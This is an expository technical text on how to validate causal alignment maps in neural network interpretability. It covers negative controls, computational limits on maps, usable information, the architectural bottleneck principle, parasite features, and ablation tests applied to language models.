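A negative control is a case in which a sound method should find nothing. The paper's title refers to a famous one from 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In the standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions shown. The researchers had run a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran, so some came out positive by chance.

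For alignment maps, the simplest rule of this kind is a subtraction:

adjusted score = IIA on the trained network − IIA on the control,

where both scores come from the same map class, the same amount of data and the same fitting procedure. The control can be a different network, such as one with random weights, or the same network with a different task.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) used the second kind in *CausalGym*, a benchmark that compares methods for finding linguistic variables in language models. DAS was the only method compared that trained directly on the effects of interventions. Earlier work had found that a variant of it could produce large effects even in a randomly initialised model or with irrelevant words as labels. The benchmark therefore pairs each task with a control task that replaces the two correct next words with "dog" and "give". In a gender agreement task, for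 instance, "dog" becomes the correct next word wherever one pronoun was, and "give" wherever the other was. Each method's selectivity is its effect on the real task minus its effect on the control task, where the effect is how far an intervention shifts the odds from the base's answer to the source's.

The relabelling leaves the sentences in the same two groups, so a map can read the same variable in both tasks and only has to steer the model towards different words. A high score on the control task shows that the map can steer the model towards almost any word, but not whether it reads gender or some other property that divides the sentences in the same way.

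*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. The researcher applies the whole method to B randomised networks, counts how many score at least as high as the trained one, and calculates

p = (1 + that number) / (B + 1).

If a trained network were no different from the randomised ones, p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold. The paper treats IIA as one of the scores that need such a test, because researchers usually report it as a single number with no measure of uncertainty.

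Its experiments use linear probes, not alignment maps, but they show how much the baseline matters. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive far better than random guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. According to the paper, the other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words and remains after passing through random layers.

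An adjusted score therefore measures what training added, which is not always what the claim is about. If a network uses a variable that was already easy to read from its input, subtracting the score on a random network could remove most of the credit for a true claim. The right control depends on the question, and the paper lists several other controls, including partly trained checkpoints, networks with only one block reinitialised, and random rotations of the hidden state. Rotation seems especially useful for alignment maps. It keeps every variable readable but breaks the match between the direction that carries a variable and the direction to which the later layers respond, so a map that still scores well must be supplying that connection itself.

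The subtraction fails when a map is strong enough to score near 100% on both networks. For example, a network could have the same four hidden states as the AND network but an output layer that outputs only b. This network does not compute a AND b, since it outputs 1 for the input (0, 1). The theorem's construction lets us choose the output after every swap between two different inputs, so all 12 such swaps match the algorithm. The same construction gives 12 out of 12 in the AND network, so the adjusted score is zero for both the true claim that the layer holds a and the false claim that it holds a XOR b.

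This ceiling problem occurs in language models as well as toy networks. Sutter and colleagues' largest maps fitted trained and untrained language models equally well. A zero difference in such a case is uninformative and doesn't show that the trained network lacks the variable. In the significance test, every random network then ties with the trained one, so p equals 1 for every claim.

One way to avoid the ceiling is to compare the two frontiers at every level of complexity and use the map class with the largest gap. This works for a nonlinear code if some map class can decode it but is too weak to succeed on a random network. If every class that can decode it also succeeds on random networks, there is no gap at any level, and the rule misses a variable that the network uses.

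If the trained network solves the task with a different algorithm from the one claimed, the claim can still get a positive adjusted score, because training may have made the claimed variable easier to read and steer. The control then has to be a network built to run the rival algorithm, like the two networks that Sutter and colleagues trained on the task with three pairs of objects. Researchers can build such networks for small tasks, but for most behaviours of a language model nobody knows what the rival algorithms are.

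### Limiting the map's computation

A short program can perform the whole computation, so limiting a map's description length may not prevent the map from doing so. Such a map can also overwhelm a control score. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed limiting the amount of computation the map can perform. He was replying to the old argument that every physical system implements every computation, and one of his examples is a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. With a suitable code, someone could translate each chess position into a state of the water and translate a later state back into a good move.

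Aaronson argues that the claim "a waterfall plays chess" has content only if a device too weak to play chess could translate between chess positions and the waterfall's states. Otherwise the translator may be working out the moves itself, in which case an equally good chess program could leave out the waterfall and use similar time and memory.

Complexity theorists already use this safeguard when they convert one type of problem into another. A method for converting timetabling problems into graph-colouring problems has to be fast, because a slow one could solve the timetabling problem first and then output a trivial graph. That conversion would show nothing about how the two types of problem are related.

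For alignment maps, the waterfall is the network and the translator is the map together with its inverse. Aaronson's argument suggests a test that removes the network:

1. Fit a map from the chosen class and measure its IIA on new swaps.
2. Train a stand-alone model of the same size and depth to predict the algorithm's answer from the raw base and source inputs.
3. Train another such model on hidden states from an untrained copy of the network.
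4. Credit the network only if the IIA is clearly higher than the accuracy of both stand-alone models.

The third step is necessary because a map too weak to compute the algorithm from the raw inputs may be able to compute it from random features of them. Very wide random layers helped the rotations that Geiger and colleagues tested.

By this standard, the nonlinear results on hierarchical equality are weak evidence. The network solves the task almost perfectly with about 850 parameters. By the earlier count, the ten-layer reversible map has 5,600, more than six times as many as the network it is meant to interpret. A model of that size could almost certainly learn the task on its own. The 410-million-parameter language model is far larger than any of its maps, but a map has to be weaker than the algorithm for this one task, not the whole model, and that algorithm only needs to identify which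 of two names appears twice.

The limit handles the hard case in which a network uses a rival algorithm. In the AND network, the XOR map computes *a* XOR *b*, the same step the network is claimed to perform. The map that recovers *a* is a rotation, which computes neither XOR nor AND. The limit therefore rules out the XOR claim but allows the claim about *a*. As with linear maps, the verdicts would be reversed if the network stored *a* XOR *b* instead of *a*.

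The rule accepts a nonlinear code when decoding it takes much less work than running the algorithm. For example, it would accept a network that runs a long calculation and stores the intermediate results in a curved or tangled form. On a very small task, though, almost any nonlinear map can do the whole computation, so the rule comes close to allowing only linear maps. This is a drawback because the nonlinear codes researchers understand best tend to come from networks that perform small tasks.

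The rule also has no natural threshold for a single network. Complexity theory compares how the work grows as problems get larger, and a network with a fixed input size shows the work at only one size. A closer analogue would be to fit maps for two-, four- and eight-digit addition and check whether the map has to grow as fast as the algorithm's work. Even then, the rule only prevents the map from doing the entire computation. A map too weak to do all of the algorithm's steps could still do half of them, and we would credit the network with them all.

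### How abstraction metrics performed on known systems

All these rules need testing on cases where the right answer is known. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty metrics this way, but not rules for choosing a map's complexity. Their ten systems include a simulated gas described by the ideal gas law, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, an adding circuit and a classic microprocessor. The only neural network is a small transformer compiled from a program that ranks numbers. For each system, they wrote a correct high-level explanation and matched it to the low-level simulation by hand.

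They then made invalid versions. In the adding circuit, one explanation replaces XOR with OR, and another inverts an internal carry but compensates later, so the final answer stays correct. In the gene network, one version maps the variable to the wrong cells. In the microprocessor, one bit of a register is stuck at 0. They also raised the density of the gas until the ideal gas law no longer applied, and added noise to several systems. They measured error on a scale from 0 to 1, and expected a good metric to give at most 0.10 for a valid explanation and at least 0.15 for an invalid one.

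Metrics based on interventions best separated valid from invalid explanations. Metrics that compare ordinary outputs, sensitivity to inputs or information content, including scores that subtract a complexity penalty, were less reliable. This supports the earlier point about description length, since a complexity penalty cannot make up for data without interventions.

Méloux and colleagues also designed six failures that are hard or impossible to detect from ordinary runs. They compared IIA with their own metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE). CAE sets one or more variables to random values and averages the disagreement between the explanation and the system. It also takes the unmapped variables, which the explanation treats as irrelevant, replaces their values with noise, and counts any resulting change in the mapped outputs as an error. The table shows which metrics significantly separated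 the valid and invalid versions over 100 runs.

| What is wrong with the explanation | IIA | CAE without unmapped variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that affects the number of prey | No | No | Yes |
| It omits a backup path to the output | No | No | Yes |
| It gives the wrong intermediate value but the right output | No | Yes | Yes |
| It includes a causal link that does not exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
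| It is wrong about a state that no input produces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It omits a real link from an intermediate variable to the output | No | Yes | Yes |

The backup path shows why unmapped variables matter. In the explanation, an input sets M and M sets the output. The invalid system actually computes M OR (A XOR B), where A and B are unmapped. As long as A and B stay equal, the extra term is 0 and every swap of M gives the predicted result, so only changing A and B independently reveals the second path.

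An alignment map also leaves some coordinates unassigned, so a researcher could disturb them and check that the output stays the same. In a neural network, however, random noise can push the hidden state outside the range that real inputs produce, and a changed output may then be weak evidence about normal operation. The benchmark shows a mild form of this problem in the case with an unreachable state, where disturbing the unmapped variables raised the valid explanation's error and made the invalid one harder to detect. The evidence for this check comes mainly from the six designed failures, because at most two of the ten main systems had any unmapped variables.

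About 30 interventions were enough to detect an invalid explanation in most systems, but rare errors took more. In the compiled transformer, Méloux and colleagues tested an explanation that was wrong only when the first number in the sequence was the smallest. This happens less often in longer sequences, so the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to sequence length. In general, rejecting an explanation that is wrong for a fraction p of inputs takes on the order of 1/p interventions, so a high IIA on a few hundred swaps cannot exclude rare failures.

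The benchmark fixes each map in advance, so its task is easier than judging a map fitted by search. In the case with the wrong intermediate value, the system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the explanation has m = 3x and an output of (2/3)m + 3. CAE rejects this explanation because the hand-written map requires the two values of m to be equal. A fitted map that multiplied the system's value by 1.5 would make the explanation correct at every step.

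Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that CAE alone cannot rule out maps made complex enough to pass. For example, the false XOR claim about the AND network would have a full CAE of zero. Its map assigns both coordinates to variables, which leaves no unmapped coordinates to disturb, and every combination of values that an intervention can set corresponds to a real input with the predicted output.

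## Limiting the map to what later layers could read

Description length, control scores and computational limits all leave the researcher to decide how complex a map may be. The limit can instead come from the network. A hidden state feeds into a next component, such as an output layer, that can compute only certain functions, whatever its weights. If none of those functions extracts a variable, the component cannot be acting on that variable. Under this proposal, a variable counts only if the next component could extract it from natural activations, the hidden states that real inputs produce.

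### Information that a limited reader can use

The map that reads a hidden state needs some limit because the state usually contains nearly all the information in the input. Processing can't add information, in the standard sense of the term, so a variable that is decodable from a late layer is also decodable from every earlier layer and from the raw input. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". The retina's signals may determine which objects are in view, but that doesn't mean the retina recognises objects.

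Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure of information that depends on the reader. Their example is an intercepted, encrypted message. In the standard theory, it carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, even though it is almost worthless to everyone else.

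Let R be a family of readers. Each reader takes a hidden state h and gives a probability for every possible value v of a variable. The uncertainty that remains for the best reader in the family is

H_R(V | H) = the lowest average of −log₂ r(v | h) that any reader r in R can reach.

H_R(V) is the same quantity for readers that do not receive h. The usable information is the difference between the two:

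I_R(H → V) = H_R(V) − H_R(V | H).

If R contains every possible reader, this equals mutual information, the standard measure. When R is restricted, processing can increase usable information, as decrypting a message does. A layer of a network can do the same by turning a complex encoding into a simple one.

For example, suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, p and q. Each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the variable is their product, pq. A linear reader computes αp + βq + γ. Its values at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2γ, and so do its values at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). It therefore cannot be positive for the first two states, where the product is 1, and negative for the other two, where the product is −1. A linear reader can do no better than assign a probability of 50% to each value of the product in every state, which gives zero bits of usable information.

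Two ReLU units are enough to recover the product pq. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so two of them can compute an absolute value. The product follows because pq = |p + q| − 1.

| State (p, q) | Product pq | ReLU(p + q) | ReLU(−p − q) | Sum of the two units, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
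| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

For readers with two ReLU units, the same hidden state holds one full bit of usable information about the product. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of information in total but little that a given family of readers can use.

### The architectural bottleneck principle

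The definition works for any family of readers, so researchers still have to choose one. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) proposed basing the choice on the model's own architecture. To measure how much information a component could extract, they train a probe with the same architecture as that component from scratch. This generalises a common argument for linear probes, that a network's final layer is linear and so can only use what is linearly readable.

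In the example, whether the product is readable from the same hidden state depends on the next layer. A purely linear output layer can't read it, but an MLP layer can if it has at least two units, such as ReLUs, whose outputs it combines linearly.

Pimentel and colleagues applied the principle to attention heads, which a transformer uses to combine information from different words. A head has two matrices, K and Q. It scores a pair of words with representations rᵢ and rⱼ by multiplying K rᵢ with Q rⱼ, then turns each word's scores into weights that add up to 1. The probe does the same with new matrices to predict the sentence's syntax tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees.

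They trained these probes on each layer of the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. A more powerful network estimated that the average English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The table shows each model's best layer.

| Model | Best layer | Usable information | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 bits | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 bits | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 bits | 89% |

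Results for BERT in Basque, Tamil and Turkish followed the same pattern. A narrower probe with K and Q set equal, similar to those in earlier studies, recovered at most 23 bits in English. An attention head could therefore read more syntax than those studies suggested. On an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture, the full probe could not recover most of the tree.

These numbers describe what a head could extract with the best possible weights for this task. Pimentel and colleagues also scored the attention weights that BERT's own heads compute as trees. No single head came close to the probe's score, and none strongly resembled a syntax tree. The heads may extract syntax jointly, but the experiment does not show whether BERT uses syntax at all when it computes attention. Pimentel and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound, so if the usable information is close to zero,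 the component cannot be extracting the variable, but a high value does not show that it is.

A measurement can also be low because training failed to find the best reader in the family. Pimentel and colleagues expect this error to be small for a probe the size of one attention head. For a probe as large as all of BERT, they expect it to be larger than the effect of the architectural limit, so we could learn little about that limit from the measurement.

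### A reading rule for alignment maps

Let φ_v(h) be the coordinates of a hidden state h that an alignment map φ assigns to the variable. The principle suggests the following rule:

1. Identify the component that receives the hidden state next, and let R be the set of functions that its architecture could compute with any weights.
2. Train a reader from R to predict the variable from the hidden states of real inputs. Reject the claim if the usable information is well below the variable's total uncertainty.
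3. Search only for maps whose φ_v belongs to R, and report the best IIA among them.

Step 2, which tests the variable, and step 3, which limits the map, are both necessary because a variable can be easy to read while the map reads something else. In the map used by the triviality theorem, every coordinate holds a serial number that identifies the entire hidden state. A single layer of realistic size could not compute such a number for a large set of inputs, so step 3 would exclude that map.

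The rule gives the right answer for the AND network, whose output layer adds two neurons and applies a threshold. The false XOR claim fails because a linear reader can extract a but not a XOR b, which depends on whether two bits agree, just as the product depends on whether two signs agree. Now suppose we insert an MLP layer with two ReLU units before the output and train it so that the network still computes a AND b. The new layer could read a XOR b if its weights were different, and all 16 swaps still match the algorithm, so the rule becomes more permissive and the false claim passes, even though the network computes the same function.

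Real MLP layers have thousands of units, so a single layer can read complex variables. By the same construction as in the table, n ReLU units can read the product of n signs. It is also unclear which component comes next in a transformer, because attention heads and an MLP layer both read the hidden state and skip connections carry it to every later layer. If all the later layers together count as one reader, nearly every variable is readable, and the retina problem returns. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person's visual system does decode objects from the retina's signals, so the retina would represent objects if that entire system were the reader.

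Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive a family of readers from the architecture in a different way. They prove, under standard assumptions, that if two models have linear final layers and always give the same output scores, their last hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. They argue that a family of readers should not depend on which of these equivalent models we study. If the family must also be a finite-dimensional linear space, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear readers have degree 1, and the product pq has degree 2.

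Probes that multiply two linear readings beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points of AUROC (random guessing gets 50%) on a task about agreement between words, across several sizes of the Pythia language model. A degree-2 family would count pq as readable even before a linear output layer, where the bottleneck principle rejects it. Lee and Kondor's criterion makes the verdict independent of the choice of coordinates, but it does not require that the next layer can compute what the probe computes. The researcher must also choose the degree.

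### What the rule leaves open

The rule limits how the map reads a variable, but a swap also uses the inverse map to write a new hidden state. That state only has to give the source's value when the map reads it again.

For a linear map that swaps one coordinate, let w be the direction it reads. The state after the swap is

h_base + (w·h_source − w·h_base) u,

where u is the direction along which the inverse writes. Invertibility requires w·u = 1, but u can also have a large component in any direction that w ignores. Allowing only rotations would remove this freedom but bring back the linear limit.

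In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. With different weights, the next layer could read this neuron, so gender passes the reading test. The map can then write the swapped gender into the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

A nonlinear inverse can even supply part of the algorithm. Take the network from the previous section that has the AND network's hidden states but outputs only b. After undoing the 20-degree turn, its states have coordinates (s, t) = (a, b), and the output is 1 when t is above 0.5. Suppose we claim that it computes v = a and then v AND b. The variable a is linearly readable, so it passes. Now use the map

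φ(s, t) = (s, 0.4ˢ t),

which leaves s unchanged and multiplies t by 0.4 when s is 1. If the base is (1, 1) and the source has a = 0, the mapped base is (1, 0.4) and the swap gives (0, 0.4). The inverse leaves t at 0.4, so the output falls to 0, as the claimed algorithm predicts.

With this map, 14 of the 16 swaps match, compared with 12 when the map is the identity. In the two failures, the base is (0, 1) and the source also has a = 0, so the swap changes nothing and the network gives its ordinary wrong answer. The map recovers a linearly and perfectly, but its inverse adds an influence of a on the output that is absent from the network.

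### Usable information and used information

Baker and colleagues reviewed what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean when they say that a system represents something. They distinguish four properties that an internal state can have: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, the information is in a format that later parts of the system could use, and those parts actually use it. A rat looking for food in a maze may have detailed information about the texture of the walls in a readable format, but that information doesn't help it find the way. Information at the retina about an object's identity is useful to many animals, but it needs more processing before a simple reader could extract it.

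They sort existing views into three levels.

| Level | What makes a state a representation | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | It depends statistically on something | A correlation of any form |
| 2. Usability | Its information is relevant to a goal, in a format that later parts could process, or both | A simple decoder, usually linear |
| 3. Use | It has a causal effect on later processing or behaviour | An intervention on the state |

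The reading rule belongs to level 2. Baker and colleagues note that results at this level depend on what the researcher assumes about the reader, and that using a linear decoder for every system ignores differences between systems. The architectural bottleneck principle replaces the researcher's assumption with a fact about the network, but it does not move the claim to level 3, because information that a system could use may have no effect on what it does.

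A state can also have an effect without containing the expected variable in readable form. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the positions that correspond to objects changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little information about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from those positions, but replacing the activations there no longer changed the answer.

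A reading rule would therefore accept the final-layer positions, which have no effect on the answer. It would probably reject the claim that the middle-layer positions hold the count. That may well be correct, since these positions could carry intermediate signals that later layers turn into a count. But it would be wrong to conclude that they play no part in counting. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends linking any information found in a state to later states or to behaviour, usually by removing or changing that information.

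### The readout fallacy

Even when a later network is shown to use some information, the earlier layers may not have computed it. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (Kalburge and Lengyel, 2025) shows this for networks that combine uncertain evidence. Such a network receives two noisy cues about one quantity, and its best estimate gives more weight to the more reliable cue. Kalburge and Lengyel ask whether its hidden layer represents a posterior, the probability of each possible value given the cues.

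An earlier study by Orhan and Ma tested this. They trained a network on two cues, froze it, and attached its hidden layer to a larger network that also received a third cue. The larger network used all three cues optimally. The frozen layer therefore seems to represent how uncertain the first two cues are, since the larger network needs that information to weigh them against the third.

Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a "copycat" network, whose hidden layer merely copies the two cues, would pass the same test, because the raw cues contain everything the larger network needs to compute the posterior. They use the term "readout fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a layer has computed a posterior because it contains enough information for a later network to compute one.

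To fix this, they require the layer to discard information that isn't needed to compute the posterior. They trained one probe to recover the posterior from the hidden layer and another to reconstruct the original cues. In networks trained to combine two cues, or to estimate the sum of two separately encoded quantities, the posterior was readable, but the cues were generally about as easy to reconstruct as in the copycat, so the networks had reformatted their inputs without reducing them to a posterior.

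The product example has the same ambiguity. If p and q are the network's raw inputs, the network has not yet computed anything, and an MLP layer that reads pq would compute the product itself. But an earlier part of the network might have computed a variable v through a long calculation and stored it as p = vq, using some other bit q, which would make the hidden state a real nonlinear code for v. The hidden states in the two cases can be identical, and so can the usable information about the variable available to the next layer.

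One way to separate these cases is to apply the same family of readers to the raw input X and credit the earlier layers only with the gain:

gain = I_R(H → V) − I_R(X → V).

If p and q are the inputs, the gain is zero. If v took a long calculation, a small reader would learn little about v from the raw input, and the gain would be close to one bit. This is less strict than requiring the layer to discard everything else, which would reject ordinary layers that hold several variables. Kalburge and Lengyel likewise count a layer as a weak representation if the posterior is readable from a linear subspace, even when the rest of the layer keeps other information.

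### Untrained networks and trained weights

An untrained network has the same architecture as a trained one, so the reading rule allows the same family of readers for both. Any difference in the results must come from the hidden states. For syntax trees, the hidden states differed enough that the attention probe recovered most of the tree from trained models but not from the untrained one.

The rule would probably also have excluded the eight-layer reversible networks that Sutter and colleagues aligned with an untrained language model. Such a map chains 16 steps of the form x₁ + F(x₂), which a single MLP layer probably could not match. An MLP layer could compute something similar to one such step, so the rule might have allowed the one-layer maps. However, these did not reach perfect IIA on the untrained model.

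For simple variables, the hidden states do not differ enough. If p and q are the inputs and an untrained layer multiplies them by a random invertible matrix, a reader with two ReLU units can undo the matrix and recover the product exactly. Kalburge and Lengyel found something similar in the networks that estimate a sum. A linear probe recovered the posterior less well than a nonlinear one, and training did not significantly change the gap.

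The rule therefore also has to include the trained weights of the later layers. *From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows what a newly trained probe can miss. The paper measures how well the correct next token (a word or part of a word) can be predicted from each layer of a language model, using either a newly trained linear probe or the model's own frozen output layer. When the model was trained further on mathematics problems, the probe's score changed by no more than 0.10 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) under any of the training methods tested. Under two methods based on reinforcement learning, the score through the frozen output layer fell by as much as 0.83 nats. The information was still there, but the model's output layer had become worse at reading it. In the early layers, part of the gap between the two scores exists because the hidden states are not yet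 in the form the output layer needs. Dai and colleagues therefore focus on how training changes the gap rather than on its absolute size.

A compromise is to freeze the next component and train only a linear reader on its outputs. Suppose two trained networks each feed the state (p, q) into two ReLU units. In the first, the units compute ReLU(p + q) and ReLU(−p − q), and the product pq is their sum minus 1. In the second, they compute ReLU(p) and ReLU(q), which are 1 for a positive sign and 0 for a negative one, and no linear combination of these gives the product. A reader with free weights recovers one bit from both networks, but a linear reader on the frozen units recovers one bit from the first and none from the second.

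But this compromise can fail for an untrained component. Suppose a unit happens to have weights of 2 and 1, and a skip connection carries p and q past it, as in a transformer. Then

pq = 2 ReLU(2p + q) − 2p − q − 2,

which holds for all four states. Nothing about this unit is specific to the product, and almost any other pair of random weights would do. The linear reader turns an accidental response into the variable.

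Any part of the readout that a researcher fits can supply a step that the network lacks. To rule this out, the researcher has to use the network's own trained weights for every step from the hidden state to the output. The experiment then measures how the network's output changes when someone alters or removes the variable, rather than what the later layers could read.

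## Testing whether later layers use the variable

In every interchange intervention, the network's trained later layers produce the output. If swapping a variable changes that output as the algorithm predicts, a researcher can control the output through the alignment map. This doesn't establish downstream use, the stronger claim that the later layers rely on the variable when nobody intervenes. The inverse of the map can place the hidden state wherever the later layers give the wanted output, even if the variable never moves it there on real inputs.

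### How a swap can steer the output

Suppose a language model has to choose a verb after a subject such as "the man next to the counter" or "the woman next to the counter". Its hidden state has two coordinates. The first, d, is −1 if the subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The second, s, records grammatical number and is always −1 here because all the subjects are singular. The later layers ignore d and choose a plural verb if s is above 0 and a singular verb otherwise.

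Now take the false claim that gender controls the verb, so that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". The map

φ(d, s) = (d, s − 1.5d)

is linear and invertible, and its inverse adds 1.5d back to the second coordinate. With a masculine base and a feminine source, the swap works as follows:

1. The map sends the base (−1, −1) to (−1, 0.5).
2. Replacing the first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 0.5).
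3. The inverse turns this into (1, 2), because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.
4. Since s is now above 0, the later layers choose a plural verb, as the false algorithm predicts.

| Base | Source | State after the swap | Network's verb | Algorithm's verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Feminine | (1, 2) | Plural | Plural |
| Feminine | Masculine | (−1, −4) | Singular | Singular |
| Masculine | Masculine | (−1, −1) | Singular | Singular |
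| Feminine | Feminine | (1, −1) | Singular | Plural |

Swaps between subjects of the same gender leave the state unchanged, so the network gives its ordinary answer. That answer differs from the false algorithm's prediction only when both subjects are feminine. The IIA is therefore 75% if all four kinds of pair are equally common, and 100% if the data contain only pairs that differ in gender.

### Parasite features

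In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues define the two directions used to build such a map. A discriminative direction separates inputs that have some property from inputs that lack it. The hidden state's projection onto this direction is above some threshold t₁ for every input with the property and below −t₁ for every input without it. A steering direction controls an output behaviour. The network shows the behaviour whenever the hidden state's projection onto this direction is above a second threshold t₂, and doesn't show it whenever the projection is below −t₂.

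An alignment map finds a parasite feature if it uses a discriminative direction to move the hidden state along a steering direction when the two directions are causally independent in the network. Sutter and colleagues do not fully define independence, but they give two conditions and think either is generally sufficient. One is that the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The other is that moving along the discriminative direction does not affect the boundary at which the steering direction changes the output.

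Their theorem gives conditions under which an invertible linear map can join any two such directions. The directions must not be parallel, and the hidden states must satisfy

gap / spread > (max + t₂) / (2t₁).

Here "gap" is the smallest distance along the steering direction between any hidden state and the steering thresholds. "Max" is the largest distance of any hidden state from zero along that same direction. "Spread" is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class.

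The inequality guarantees that a suitable multiplier m exists. A swap moves the state along the steering direction by m times the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction. Inputs from different classes differ by more than 2t₁, and m must be large enough for that difference to carry any state across the boundary. It must also be small enough that a swap within a class, where inputs differ by at most the spread, leaves the state on the same side. In the gender example m is 1.5, so the difference of 2 between the genders moves s by 3. If d varied between 0.9 and 1.1 among feminine subjects, a swap between two of them would move s by at most 0.3, too little to reach 0.

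The inequality does not depend on whether the network ever connects the two directions. But for same-class pairs, the proof shows only that the intervention leaves the output unchanged, so the output matches the algorithm's only if it already did without the intervention. The theorem therefore also requires that the network perform the task without interventions, which the model in the gender example does not. For this reason, Sutter and colleagues require only that same-gender swaps leave the odds of the two verbs unchanged in their agreement experiment. All four rows of the table meet this requirement.

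A second theorem covers rotations, under stricter conditions. A rotation reads and writes a single coordinate along the same direction, so it cannot amplify a small difference. In the gender example, no rotation that swaps one coordinate can raise s above 0. If gender had the values −3 and 3, a rotation that reads and writes along the diagonal would work. Swapping a feminine source into a masculine base would turn (−3, −1) into (0, 2), making the verb plural. Restricting the map to rotations therefore blocks a parasite feature only when the discriminative signal is too weak.

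### Parasite features in language models

Sutter and colleagues tested the false gender rule on a Pythia model with one billion parameters. They fitted maps to 400 pairs of sentences, tested them on 50 other pairs, and made the swap at the last token of the subject. They used the same class of maps as in the carry example, which they call "rotation+linear". Each map applies a rotation, then an invertible matrix to two coordinates, one of which is swapped. Rotations alone had some effect on the verb, but adding the matrix made the effect stronger and more consistent across layers.

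The result varied between models. In Qwen2 1.5B, a rotation at the best layer multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 8, and rotation+linear multiplied them by about 17. In GPT-2 Medium, the multipliers were about 13 and 12, respectively. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotations in GPT-2 Medium themselves found parasite features.

This false claim does little harm because nobody would seriously propose that English verbs agree with gender. Addition is a more worrying case because a researcher might well expect a model to compute a carry. The algorithm adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately, then adds one to the tens if the ones digits add up to more than 9. For example, there is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. Replacing the first problem's carry with the second's should change the first answer to 81.

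Llama 3.1 8B answers more than 99% of such problems correctly. Rotations could not find a carry in the model, but rotation+linear could. The maps were fitted on 34,400 pairs, and the swaps worked well on held-out problems. The carry may need a slightly more flexible map, or the map may detect whether there is a carry and then raise or lower the answer by ten through an unrelated direction.

To tell these apart, Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to make the carry add or subtract numbers other than 10. For every number from 1 to 9, the swaps gave the intended answer at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible algorithm for addition would use the carry to add 7 to the total, for example. The method works equally well for these rules, so its success for 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the carry in this form.

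They found another parasite feature in sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The adjectives determine whether the sentiment is positive, but a map could make the sentiment appear to depend on whether the subject was entertainment or food. Swapping the topic made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other label, on nouns and adjectives that did not occur in training.

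### Intervention landscapes and ablation

The two coordinates of a rotation+linear map can be drawn as a plane. Sutter and colleagues used this plane for a diagnostic they call an intervention landscape. For each point they tested, they moved the hidden state of a randomly chosen test prompt to that point and recorded how the output changed. Then they marked where the hidden states of the real prompts lay.

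For the gender rule, one diagonal of the plane separated masculine from feminine prompts, and the other separated singular from plural outputs. All the real prompts lay in a region where the output did not change. The carry had the same structure. In the comparison landscape for ordinary subject-verb agreement in number, singular prompts lay in the singular region and plural prompts in the plural region, so one direction could both separate the inputs and control the output.

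The gender example has the same geometry. Real states are at (−1, −1) and (1, −1), so they differ only horizontally, while the output changes only as s moves upwards. A perpendicular arrangement is evidence of a parasite feature, but the diagnostic can miss some cases because, as Sutter and colleagues point out, discriminative and steering directions can be unrelated without being perpendicular.

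Ablation is a more direct test of whether later layers use the variable. It involves removing the supposed variable and checking whether the network still performs its task. For the carry, the researchers removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found and ran the remaining layers as usual.

| Intervention on Llama 3.1 8B | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| Remove the subspace found for the carry | 98.8% |
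| Remove a random two-dimensional subspace (ten trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

Removing this subspace lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. If the model relied on it for carrying, many more sums with a carry should have gone wrong. Intervening on the subspace could therefore control the answer even though the model hardly needed it to add correctly. The model could still represent a carry elsewhere, or in a nonlinear form.

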